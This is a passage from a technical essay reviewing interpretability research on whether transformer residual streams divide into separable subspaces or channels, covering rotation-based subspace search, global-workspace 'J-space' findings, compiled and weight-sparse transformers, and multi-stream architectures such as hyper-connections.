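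Huang and Hahn's method, neighbour distance minimisation, looks for the rotation that makes these distances small in every subspace at once. It rotates each activation $h_n$ to $\hat h_n = Rh_n$, cuts the result into $S$ blocks of coordinates, and solves

$$\min_R \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left\| \hat h_n^{(s)} - \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)} \right\| \qquad \text{with } R^\top R = I$$

where $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of activation $n$ in block $s$ and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour in that block. An activation can have a different neighbour in each block.

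There is also a statistical reason to expect independent parts. Nearby neighbours indicate low entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a set of values is. The dependence among the subspaces is their total correlation,

$$C = \sum_{s} H(X_s) - H(X_1, \dots, X_S)$$

where $H(X_s)$ is the entropy of one subspace and the last term is the entropy of the whole stream. $C$ is zero when the subspaces are independent. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole, so reducing the separate entropies reduces $C$. The link is loose, because entropy depends on the logarithms of the distances and the method minimises the distances themselves.

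A rotation can't determine how many subspaces there should be, so the method starts with small ones, of 32 dimensions each in GPT-2 small. It regularly estimates the mutual information between pairs of subspaces, which is how much the contents of one reveal about the other. It merges pairs whose mutual information is high for their size and stops when no such pairs remain. In the toy networks this recovered the groups almost exactly, although in the larger ones the search sometimes got stuck with two groups mixed together.

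### Tests on known circuits

Huang and Hahn tested the method on facts that earlier work had located in GPT-2 small. Four tests use facts from name completion: the previous token, the position of the repeated name at two different depths, and the repeated name itself. The fifth uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should favour endings above 32.

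For each test, they swapped one subspace at a time and measured how unevenly the effects were distributed, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for the whole effect. One huge subspace would raise the coefficient simply by holding most of the stream, so they also computed it per dimension and per unit of variance. The table gives the average over the three versions and five tests.

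| Division of the stream | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| The original coordinates | 0.21 |
| A random rotation | 0.21 |
| Main directions of variation (better of two orderings) | 0.38 |
| Clusters of features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.56 |
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns features by reconstructing the residual stream from a few active units at a time. Huang and Hahn consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory.

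The result was clearest for the previous token. Swapping one 64-dimensional subspace at layer 4 lowered the right name's lead by 3.60, while no other subspace lowered it by more than 0.03. Merullo and colleagues had found no narrow channel between a head that records the previous token and an induction head. Both results can be true, because 64 dimensions is the full width of a head in this model, and the channel may use all of it. In the year test, swapping one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of valid answers by 30 percentage points, compared with 5 for the next. Information about the repeated name was less concentrated, with a coefficient of 0.50 before the adjustments for size and variance.

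The score of 0.71 comes from the best of 24 settings, which was chosen using the same five tests that produced the score. This probably inflates it a little, but 22 of the 24 settings scored above 0.56. A bigger concern is that the division depends partly on the text used to find it. When Huang and Hahn found the subspaces using text similar to GPT-2's training data instead of a more varied collection, the score fell at all six settings they compared, to between 0.54 and 0.61.

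The search is less likely to find misleading directions like those Makelov and colleagues described. It doesn't use the model's output, so it doesn't favour a direction merely because swapping along it changes the answer.

### What the parts hold

To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn took an activation, searched about 1.2 million others for those pointing in nearly the same direction within that subspace, and looked at what the corresponding texts had in common. They found 11 subspaces at layer 4.

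| Content at layer 4 | Subspaces | Total dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| The last few tokens, in slightly different ways | 5 | 512 |
| Whether a token has been repeated | 1 | 64 |
| The previous token | 1 | 64 |
| Position in the text | 1 | 32 |
| Topic | 1 | 32 |
| Unclear | 2 | 64 |

Much of the division doesn't look like a set of modules with distinct jobs, because five subspaces with closely related contents take up two thirds of the stream. The repetition subspace encodes repetition only when a fairly uncommon token recurs, and otherwise mostly encodes the current token. Huang and Hahn suggest that this might be a default state, or that the search failed to separate two subspaces. A component that relied on this subspace would need to distinguish the two cases.

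There is better evidence that the model reuses its subspaces. The subspace that holds the year at layer 9 also holds the output of induction in ordinary text, including a copied "10" and part of a word. The model therefore seems to use a general channel for copied material in the year task, rather than one specific to years.

Huang and Hahn also applied the method to one layer each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. Nobody has mapped detailed circuits in these models, so they used prompts that contradict what the model had learned in training. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later asks for his field. Qwen answered "Literature" about 60% of the time. Replacing both mentions of his name with an invented one keeps the statement in the text but leaves the model with no learned knowledge about the person. When Huang and Hahn transferred one 256-dimensional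 subspace from a run with the invented name, Qwen always followed the text, as it did when they transferred the whole stream. Transferring the same subspace from a run in which they disrupted only the earlier statement had no such effect. A different, 64-dimensional subspace mattered for using the statement.

In Qwen, cutting the original coordinates into blocks gave many fairly independent subspaces, which fits the evidence that training makes individual coordinates special. The method found subspaces that were even more independent.

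Independence here describes the activations on a body of text. Two subspaces can vary independently while hundreds of neurons read both, so the result doesn't show that access is restricted. Huang and Hahn propose using the weights to find which subspaces each head reads and writes, and building circuits from those connections. They learned a separate division for each layer, so building circuits would also require matching subspaces across layers. Because the method assumes perpendicular subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, it can't isolate a one-dimensional signal like the one between the inhibition heads and the name mover.

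### Units, rotations and linear maps

The assumption that modules are perpendicular may be too strict. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) distinguishes three levels of modularity by the kind of map $Q$ needed to separate two functions.

1. Unit-level: each function has its own units, so reordering the coordinates is enough.
2. Orthogonal: a rotation separates them into perpendicular subspaces.
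3. Linear: an invertible matrix separates them, and the subspaces need not be perpendicular.

Each level includes the ones above it. At the linear level, Saha and colleagues limit the matrix's condition number, the ratio of the most it stretches any direction to the least. Without a limit, the matrix could magnify tiny differences enough to separate functions that are almost indistinguishable.

The linear level is the one that matters for a residual stream, because read and write directions need not match. The earlier writers' directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), aren't perpendicular, so no rotation can give each writer its own coordinate. The matrix whose rows are the two read directions that separated them, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), does give each writer its own coordinate, and its condition number is 2.

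To test whether a separation is real, Saha and colleagues borrow the double dissociation from neuropsychology. If damage to one brain region impairs recognising faces but not objects, and damage to another does the reverse, the two abilities probably rely on different machinery. In a network, they apply $Q$, set one subspace's coordinates to zero, map back with $Q^{-1}$, and let the network continue. Their score is

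$$\min(a_1, a_2) - \max(b_1, b_2)$$

or zero if this difference is negative. Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the losses of accuracy on the tasks that the two ablations target, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the losses on the tasks that they should spare.

One of their networks classifies either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue, with 87.2% accuracy on both. Removing its motion subspace lowers accuracy on motion by 36.4 points and on colour by 3.6. Removing its colour subspace lowers accuracy on colour by 31.4 points and on motion by 2.6. The linear map scored 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278, while reordering or rotating the units scored close to zero, whatever the size of the subspaces.

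The networks are recurrent rather than transformers, and they update a single state of 256 numbers step by step. At each step the state keeps 80% of its old value and adds something new, so it resembles a residual stream in that respect. Saha and colleagues also trained such networks on 11 tasks at once, then tried to separate two of these tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They did this for two activation functions, softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) and tanh (which squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1).

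| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A learned regrouping of the tanh network's units scored only 0.08, so someone who examined single units would have concluded that this network had no modules for the two tasks. The softplus network's score fell from 0.73 with a rotation to 0.70 with an invertible linear map. Every rotation is also an invertible linear map, so this fall can't reflect the network's structure and shows that the search doesn't always find the best map.

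The flexibility of the linear map is unlikely to have produced the result, because control maps scored much lower. In the motion and colour networks, maps trained on the true answers scored 0.261, compared with 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers and 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching.

The method also fails, as expected, on tasks that share part of their computation. For two such pairs of tasks, one of which was comparing two stimuli and comparing them after a delay, the best score at any linear setting was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. Two functions that call the same comparison routine would also score low, because deleting the routine breaks both. A low score can therefore mean either that a network reuses a part, which is good practice in software, or that its computations are entangled. In the motion and colour networks, removing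 everything outside the two subspaces lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so those dimensions also held something that both tasks used.

### Retrieval is weaker evidence than ablation

Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, dissociate "under subspace ablation". But according to their methods section, they used ablation only on the recurrent networks and evaluated the vision and language models by nearest-neighbour retrieval. The appendices contain further retrieval scores and controls for those models, but no experiment that removes a subspace and reruns the model. In the discussion, they describe such experiments as a natural next step.

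For the language models, they trained the map on 3,900 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, each with a generated sentence that had the same grammar but different words. They then took 627 new sentences and found which of 71 candidates lay nearest to each one in each subspace. In the syntax test, one candidate shared the sentence's grammar and 70 shared its meaning. In the semantics test, one shared its meaning and 70 shared its grammar. The selectivity score is the right subspace's accuracy minus the wrong one's, divided by the right one's accuracy. For the top match in GPT-2 XL, reordering the units scored 0.00 on both tests, rotation scored 0.85 on syntax and 0.48 on semantics, and the linear map scored 0.95 and 0.79.

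A linear map can sort grammar from meaning in this model's activations, but that doesn't show that the model uses the two subspaces separately. In the recurrent motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found single directions that accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the motion and colour signals. A retrieval test would have counted those directions as a success, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

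The language test also averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence, at the second-to-last layer. This average is convenient for comparing sentences, but the model keeps a separate stream for each token. In a sweep of settings on one vision model, some of the linear maps had condition numbers around 10,000. Such a separation would be fragile as an interface, because the map magnifies some small disturbances thousands of times more than others.

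### A workspace open to many readers

All these methods look for parts of the residual stream that interact little with one another. A model might also have a part that many components use. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that the brain consists of many specialised processors working largely in isolation, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. In the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have developed something with a similar function. They take no position on whether this involves subjective experience.

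To find it, they ask which directions in the stream make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final stream at that position and later ones, and averages over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

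Multiplying the unembedding by $J_\ell$ gives one vector per token in the vocabulary. The vector for "France" is the direction in which a small step raises the score of "France" the most, averaged over contexts.

Suppose a push along one direction raises that score by 2 in half of all contexts and does nothing in the rest, so its average effect is 1. Another direction might raise the score by 2 in half of the contexts and lower it by 2 in the others. Its average effect would be 0, so the lens would miss it. The averaging is meant to pick out concepts that the model is generally ready to put into words, but it leaves out representations whose effect depends on context. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, unless researchers extend it.

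Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting part of the stream the J-space. It contains only sums of a few of these vectors with positive weights. All the vectors together may span the entire stream, since a model has more tokens than stream dimensions. A subspace in the sense used so far contains the sum of any two of its points, but the J-space doesn't. With three such vectors in a plane and only one allowed at a time, it would consist of three rays, and the sum of two points on different rays would usually lie on none of them.

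The size of the J-space is hard to state because it depends on how many vectors are allowed at once, a choice that Gurnee and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary and vary. They report that few vectors are strongly active at a time and that most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. According to a summary of the paper by the company Apolo, the J-space accounts for only a few percent of the variance in the activations, but that figure is second-hand. The J-space also covers only some of the layers. The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it shows the word the model is about to produce.

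Some of the evidence comes from reading the lens. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was following an instruction to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Other evidence comes from causal tests that change the J-space. One test swaps the strengths of two token vectors in an activation and leaves everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. Another suppresses the whole J-space. With it suppressed, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

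In a third test, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in the original situations without any interruption, even though they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space in those situations, and removing them largely undid the improvement.

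They also report that the token vectors match the model's weights more broadly than other representations do, in both earlier and later layers, so many components appear able to write to the J-space and many to read from it. Unlike Wang's map, this result concerns the vectors for particular words, so it links the wide connections to recognisable content.

In the paper, Anthropic describes its own models, although readings for some open models are publicly available. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, comment on it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Their commentary is an informed review, not a replication, and followed several rounds of exchanges with the Anthropic team, which revised the report partly in response to their questions.

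### A prediction interface of constant width

Every transformer has an unembedding, which reads the final stream. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) examines how much of the stream is closely tied to the predicted token in 18 models from six families, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters.

Guda divides the stream into four perpendicular parts. P is the component along the unembedding direction of the token the model currently predicts. D consists of the directions along which the rest of the stream varies most between prompts, S consists of the next most variable directions, and F is everything else. Guda calls P, D and S together the prediction interface.

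The participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the variance, sets the number of dimensions in D and S. If the variances along a set of directions are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the ratio is $(\sum\lambda_i)^2 / \sum\lambda_i^2$. Three directions with equal variance give 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, the interface had fewer than 20 effective dimensions in every model. Its width stayed about the same across the ten instruction-tuned models, although the width of the stream varied by a factor of 2.8. The extra dimensions in larger models were therefore mainly in F.

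Some of this constancy comes from the method, which allows at most 12 dimensions each for D and S, so the interface can never exceed 25 dimensions, however wide the model is. D and S also depend on how much the prompts differ, so a set of similar questions might give a narrow interface in any model. Guda agrees that the width reflects how much the prompts require the model to distinguish. P points in a different direction whenever the predicted token changes, so it isn't a fixed location that a component could always read from.

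Even so, Guda's interventions give some reason to think the subspaces have different functions in the model. Disrupting D changed the output at once and often made the model treat the prompt as a different task, while disrupting S changed the output only several tokens later and usually preserved the task. F was also necessary at every step of generation, even though its directions are only weakly aligned with the next token. The interface is therefore narrow only for the immediate prediction, and the computation behind it still uses the rest of the stream.

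### Public interface or shared state

A subspace with many readers isn't necessarily bad design. In software, one part of a program often publishes a result in a fixed format for the others to use, which is safe as long as only that part can change it. The embedding comes close to this at the start of the stream. By the test of restricted access, however, the J-space is shared state, because many components seem to write to it as well as read from it.

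In other ways, the J-space causes fewer problems than a typical global variable. Its contents have a common format, in which each direction corresponds to a word, so a component reading from it could interpret a write without knowing which component made it. It holds few concepts at once, which limits interference. Much of the model's ordinary work also seems not to depend on it. Deleting the two directions that Wang found critical for induction left the Pythia models almost unable to predict ordinary text, whereas a model with its J-space suppressed still wrote fluently. The models and methods differ, so the contrast is only suggestive.

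The training experiment shows both the benefit and the drawback of broadcasting. Changing what the model would say when interrupted also changed what it did when it wasn't interrupted. The researchers wanted that effect, but it is the same kind of coupling as in the tax program, and unwanted training effects could spread the same way.

Global workspace theory avoids some of this danger by assuming that the processors around the workspace are encapsulated. Gurnee and colleagues say that transformers have no obviously separable processors of that kind. Components that use the J-space also exchange information through the rest of the stream, where they don't have to use the common format.

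## Models built or trained with separate channels

In the models discussed so far, training decided which directions each component used. A designer can instead fix some of these choices in advance, much as a programmer declares a variable private. Ordinary models have far more components writing to the stream than the stream has dimensions, so designs that enforce separation have to widen the stream, restrict what components can write, or predict text less well.

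### Programs compiled into weights

RASP is a small programming language whose basic operations match what attention heads and MLP layers can do. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramar and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a standard transformer. Each variable in the program gets its own subspace of the residual stream.

Suppose a transformer is built to run a program that reports, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". With a vocabulary of four tokens, the current token takes four dimensions, one per possible value. A flag for "this token is x" takes a fifth, and the fraction takes a sixth. The embedding writes the token, an MLP layer reads it and writes the flag, and an attention head averages the flag over the positions so far and writes the fraction. All virtual weights between unrelated parts are zero, so unless normalisation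 couples the parts, the model passes all four tests for an interface.

The drawback is that compiled models don't learn anything. Lindner and colleagues say it is unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way. They intended the compiled models as test cases for interpretability methods, which should be able to recover a mechanism that researchers already know.

Compiled models also have far more room for their variables than trained ones, so Lindner and colleagues compressed the variables into fewer dimensions with a linear projection and studied the resulting superposition. In the six-dimensional example, suppose the flag shares a direction with the token value "x". The flag is 1 exactly when the token is "x", so the head reads 2 instead of 1 at those positions and still reads 0 elsewhere. Rescaling corrects this. If the fraction shares a direction with the token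 value "a" instead, the output is too high by 1 whenever the current token is "a". The compressed model loses restricted access in both cases but non-interference only in the second.

Later work tried to make such test cases more realistic. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a benchmark of 86 RASP programs whose compressed transformers are trained instead of produced by a linear projection. The training rewards the compressed model when swapping its internal values has the same effect as in the uncompressed one. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) generated random RASP programs and their compiled weights to train a model to recover a program from its weights.

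However, ordinary training may not produce the programmer's solution. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the inventors of RASP compared the attention patterns in their programs with those of transformers trained on the same tasks. The similarity varied, and the patterns matched only partly for string reversal.

### Programs learned by gradient descent

In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained a restricted transformer that people can convert into a readable program, as *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains. Training selects the variables that each component reads, and each component writes its result to its own variable. The variables are categorical, meaning that each holds one value from a fixed list, and each head attends to a single position.

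Gradient descent can't directly adjust a choice between variables, because there is nothing halfway between reading one and reading another. The training method replaces the choice with a random blend of the variables that gradually concentrates on one. Ignoring the randomness, suppose a head's scores for three variables are 2, 1 and 0. At first the head reads them in the proportions 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the scores by four changes the proportions to 0.98, 0.02 and almost zero, so the head effectively reads one variable.

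In these models, only one component writes each variable. Any later component can read the variable, but none can alter it. Programmers on WardsWiki considered unalterable shared variables like these harmless. The variables also meet the criteria of non-interference and stability, since each keeps its place and its list of values. But a head that must attend to one position can't average over several, and a categorical variable can't hold a blend of values. Ordinary language models probably depend on both averaging and blending.

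Two later papers suggest how common program-like structure may be and what it is useful for. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small, ordinarily trained transformers as RASP programs, then used interventions to find a small part that was sufficient for the task. They often recovered a simple program when the model still worked on inputs longer than its training inputs. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) showed how to check programs in a related language, C-RASP, with existing software for proving properties of programs. Both papers concern small, exact tasks, not ordinary text.

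### Separate streams for attention and MLP layers

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, applied a looser separation to language modelling. They split the residual stream into a sum of two vectors,

$$x = x_t + x_e$$

Only attention heads write to the token stream $x_t$, which starts as the embedding. Only MLP layers write to the context stream $x_e$, which starts at zero. MLP layers and the heads' queries and keys read the sum of both streams, but the heads' values read only the token stream. An MLP layer's output at "Fido" can therefore change which positions later heads attend to, but no head can copy that output to another position.

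The design also divides each stream into one section per head. With 516 dimensions and six heads, each section has 86. Normalisation works within a section, so a large write in one section doesn't shrink the readings in another. Three kinds of matrix control how far the sections mix:

- Dense mixing lets every section feed every other, as in an ordinary transformer, and takes 516² = 266,256 weights.
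- Kronecker mixing gives each pair of heads one number, by which it multiplies a whole section before adding it to another. This takes 36 weights, which people can read as a table of who sends to whom.
- Independent mixing gives each section its own 86-by-86 matrix and no contact with the others, for 44,376 weights in total.

Kronecker mixing and independent mixing are different restrictions, and their losses are not points on one scale of separation. Kerce and Fox present them as a hierarchy in which Kronecker mixing can do everything that independent mixing can, which is wrong because a Kronecker matrix can't change anything within a section.

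| Mixing in attention | Mixing in MLP layers | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | about 8% |

These figures understate how much separate streams raise the loss, because the first row already has two streams. In a comparison using Kronecker mixing in attention, dividing one stream into two raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67 (about 3.5%). The paper gives figures of 23 and 29 million parameters for the models, which were trained on school materials, a more orderly source than web text. Kerce and Fox acknowledge that the increase in loss may grow with scale.

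This design only partly meets the test of restricted access, because it controls which components write to each stream but not which components read from it. Even with independent mixing everywhere else, the queries and keys use dense matrices, so every head can use every section of both streams to choose the positions it attends to. The separation does make the heads more distinct. With independent mixing in attention, one head attended to the right earlier word in 48.3% of cases where a pronoun or description referred back to something. In the dense model, several heads each did so in 25% to 30% of cases.

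Kerce and Fox also deleted each stream in turn. Deleting the token stream raised the loss by 36%, and deleting the context stream raised it by 9.5%. These results show only that the model's performance depends on both streams, and more on the token stream. Kerce and Fox take them as confirmation that the streams have separate functions, but a double dissociation, of the kind Saha and colleagues used on recurrent networks, would have been better evidence for that.

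### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections instead of the streams. They trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The proportion kept fell gradually during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only a quarter of the activations at each component's inputs and outputs.

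Weight sparsity fixes the meaning of the stream's coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call channels. Rotating the stream would turn a sparse matrix into a dense one, so the stream of a weight-sparse model can't be rotated freely, as it can in an ordinary transformer. Each neuron also reads and writes only a few channels, which encourages the model to keep a concept in one channel instead of spreading it over many.

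"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" tested its models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each one, it searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value. These circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Freezing only the circuit's parts severely damaged performance on the task.

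The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. Much later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key to find the mark and the second's as a value to copy its type. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model in total, so 32 of them do something else or nothing. Access is much more restricted here than anywhere in GPT-2 small, but not as restricted as it would be for a private variable.

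A second circuit shows why access isn't enough. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, a head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to one channel as the nesting depth. But the average also depends on the length of the text. Two open brackets in ten tokens give 0.2, as does one in five, so the channel fails the test of stability. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists. Similarly capable ordinary models made the same mistakes, so they may use a similar method.

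For a given width, removing more weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions. But Gao and colleagues had not managed to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect the method ever to produce a leading model. Some concepts are still spread over several parts that also do other jobs.

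Because of the cost, they also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. This sharply raised the ordinary model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

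### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit can perform a task without matching how the model performs it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, retrained two-layer versions of these models on simple stories and repeated the search for circuits. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. But four experiments suggested that the circuits didn't match the models' computations.

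First, Drori invented a nonsense task, in which the model should continue with "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task, choosing between "he" and "she", had about ten parts.

The only head in the circuit for the real task attended equally to every token, although it attends strongly to the name in the full model. The circuit worked anyway because it kept only value channels that respond to names, so averaging over all tokens still picked out the name. Some parts also changed meaning. For example, one was active on male names in the full model but on female names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit.

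The fourth experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. If the two names always have opposite genders, a model can choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. These rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81% of those cases right, so it must mostly use the first rule. Of Drori's 100 search runs, 77 performed well enough on the original sentences to count. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences, because they had implemented the second rule.

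Normalisation partly explains this, because it enlarges the few weak remaining writes until they can determine the answer. When Drori fixed the scale at its full-model value, the circuits had to be much larger. On same-gender sentences, fixing the scale made the circuits behave more like the full model in the larger of two models, but less like it in the smaller one.

Drori blames the search, not sparse training, and the study's choices may have made things worse. It set removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori thinks in hindsight that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though this would have taken about 100 parts for choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues had written that freezing parts at their averages is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. In the comments on Drori's post, a researcher who had worked on parameter decomposition reported similar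 problems. The search can remove parts that matter but happen to cancel each other, and the commenter proposed letting an adversary decide which of the unwanted parts to remove.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights instead. It tested the coding model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and dense pair from Drori, and Pythia-70m as an ordinary control. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had explanations that passed its checks, a far larger share than in the dense models. This supports the claim that sparse training makes connections more readable, but it doesn't answer Drori's criticisms of the circuits. Sufficiency in particular remains doubtful, because a circuit that can do a task after the rest of the model is removed may not be the one the full model uses.

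### More streams, more mixing

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, also give a transformer several residual streams, but for performance. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, describe the method and a stabler version that they developed at DeepSeek. If $X_l$ holds $n$ streams as rows, each as wide as an ordinary stream, then a layer $f$ changes them as follows:

$$X_{l+1} = A\,X_l + q\,f(p\,X_l)$$

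The read weights $p$ combine all the streams into one vector, which is the layer's only input. The write weights $q$ determine how much of the layer's output goes to each stream, and the matrix $A$ mixes the streams with each other. All three can depend on the current token.

The original version was unstable, because repeated mixing could amplify a signal up to about 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues require every entry of $A$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1, which kept the amplification to about 1.6 times. They rejected leaving the streams unmixed, which would also be stable, because the streams could not then exchange information.

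With this constraint, differences between streams fade. Suppose that at each layer, each of two streams keeps 90% of its own contents and takes 10% of the other's. After ten layers, a write that went only to the first stream is split about 55 to 45 between the two. Xie and colleagues say that repeated mixing of this kind tends to fuse information across streams.

The constrained version also makes it harder for a layer to ignore an earlier write. Its read and write weights are always positive, so every layer reads at least a little from every stream and writes at least a little to each. Without this constraint, if a layer had written a vector to the first stream at strength 1 and to the second at strength 0.5, a later layer with read weights of 1 and −2 would receive 1 − 1 = 0. The report on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a model series that uses the method, gives avoiding such cancellation as a reason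 for the restriction. Within a layer, a head can still ignore directions through its own read maps, as in any transformer.

The 27-billion-parameter model with multiple streams scored 63.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 59.0% for the same model with one stream. It took 6.7% longer to train. In an early experiment on the original version, mixing between streams accounted for most of the improvement in loss.

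The streams behaved differently in smaller models. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) reports that in models trained with four streams, the streams hardly mixed after the early layers. One stream supplied most of what the layers read, received most of what they wrote, and held most of the interpretable features. Turning off most of the mixing changed perplexity on the training distribution only slightly, from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. On a different collection of web text, however, it raised the large model's perplexity from 50.95 to 55.15.

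They attribute the imbalance to the streams starting with identical contents. A small early advantage for one stream grows, because later layers read more from the larger stream and write more back to it. Giving the streams slightly different starting contents reduced the imbalance and lowered the perplexity. The aim was to use the extra capacity, not to give each stream a separate function.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested what the streams hold in a model with 781 million parameters. They set two of the four streams to zero at one layer, then restored one and measured how much of the change in predictions disappeared. Restoring one stream undid between 58% and 84% of the change on average, depending on the pair. They found no pair in which the model needed both streams. Streams 0 and 2 could each largely replace the other, while stream 3 made up for the loss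 of stream 1 better than stream 1 did for the loss of stream 3. Much of the information is therefore available in more than one stream rather than encapsulated in one, which makes the model robust.

### Whether separation holds when training can work around it

A boundary in the architecture hides information only if it blocks every path the information could take. In the Dual-Stream Transformer, the MLP layers read both streams, so they can recompute anything about a token and store it in the context stream. Kerce and Fox also tried a version that freezes the token stream at the original embeddings. Its loss was 2.66, compared with 2.67 when attention could update that stream. Kerce and Fox regard the frozen version as their most interpretable setting, because heads can then copy only raw token embeddings. However, attention heads and MLP layers now both write to the context stream, so their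 outputs are no longer kept separate as the two-stream design intended.

Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, used the training objective to give different streams different jobs. They added two or four streams to the text encoder ModernBERT and trained it for two kinds of document search, one that matches words and one that matches meanings. In the specialised models, the output for each kind of search came from its own half of the streams, while in the control models both outputs came from all of them.

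With two streams, the specialised model scored 0.4486 on average across 13 search benchmarks, where a perfect ranking scores 1. The control scored 0.4310, about the same as an ordinary one-stream model trained on both objectives (0.4315), so adding a second stream didn't help by itself. Using four streams raised the control's score slightly, to 0.4410, but the specialised model still scored higher, at 0.4529.

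The streams of the specialised models diverged only in the last layers. In earlier layers, the models' routing resembled that of the controls, and gradients from both objectives spread over all the streams. Streams that shared an objective stayed very similar throughout. The models shared most of their computation across streams and separated the results near the output, where the objectives required it.

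Even there, the separation was partial. In the final layers, the MLPs read increasingly from the word-matching streams and wrote increasingly to the meaning-matching ones. Preventing the streams from mixing directly preserved the benefit but didn't isolate them, because every layer still combined all the streams into its input. A direct test of whether information is hidden would be to train a separate probe on the streams for one objective and check whether it can recover the information the other objective needs. The similarity measurements and deletions in these studies can't show this, since two streams may look quite different and still carry the same information.
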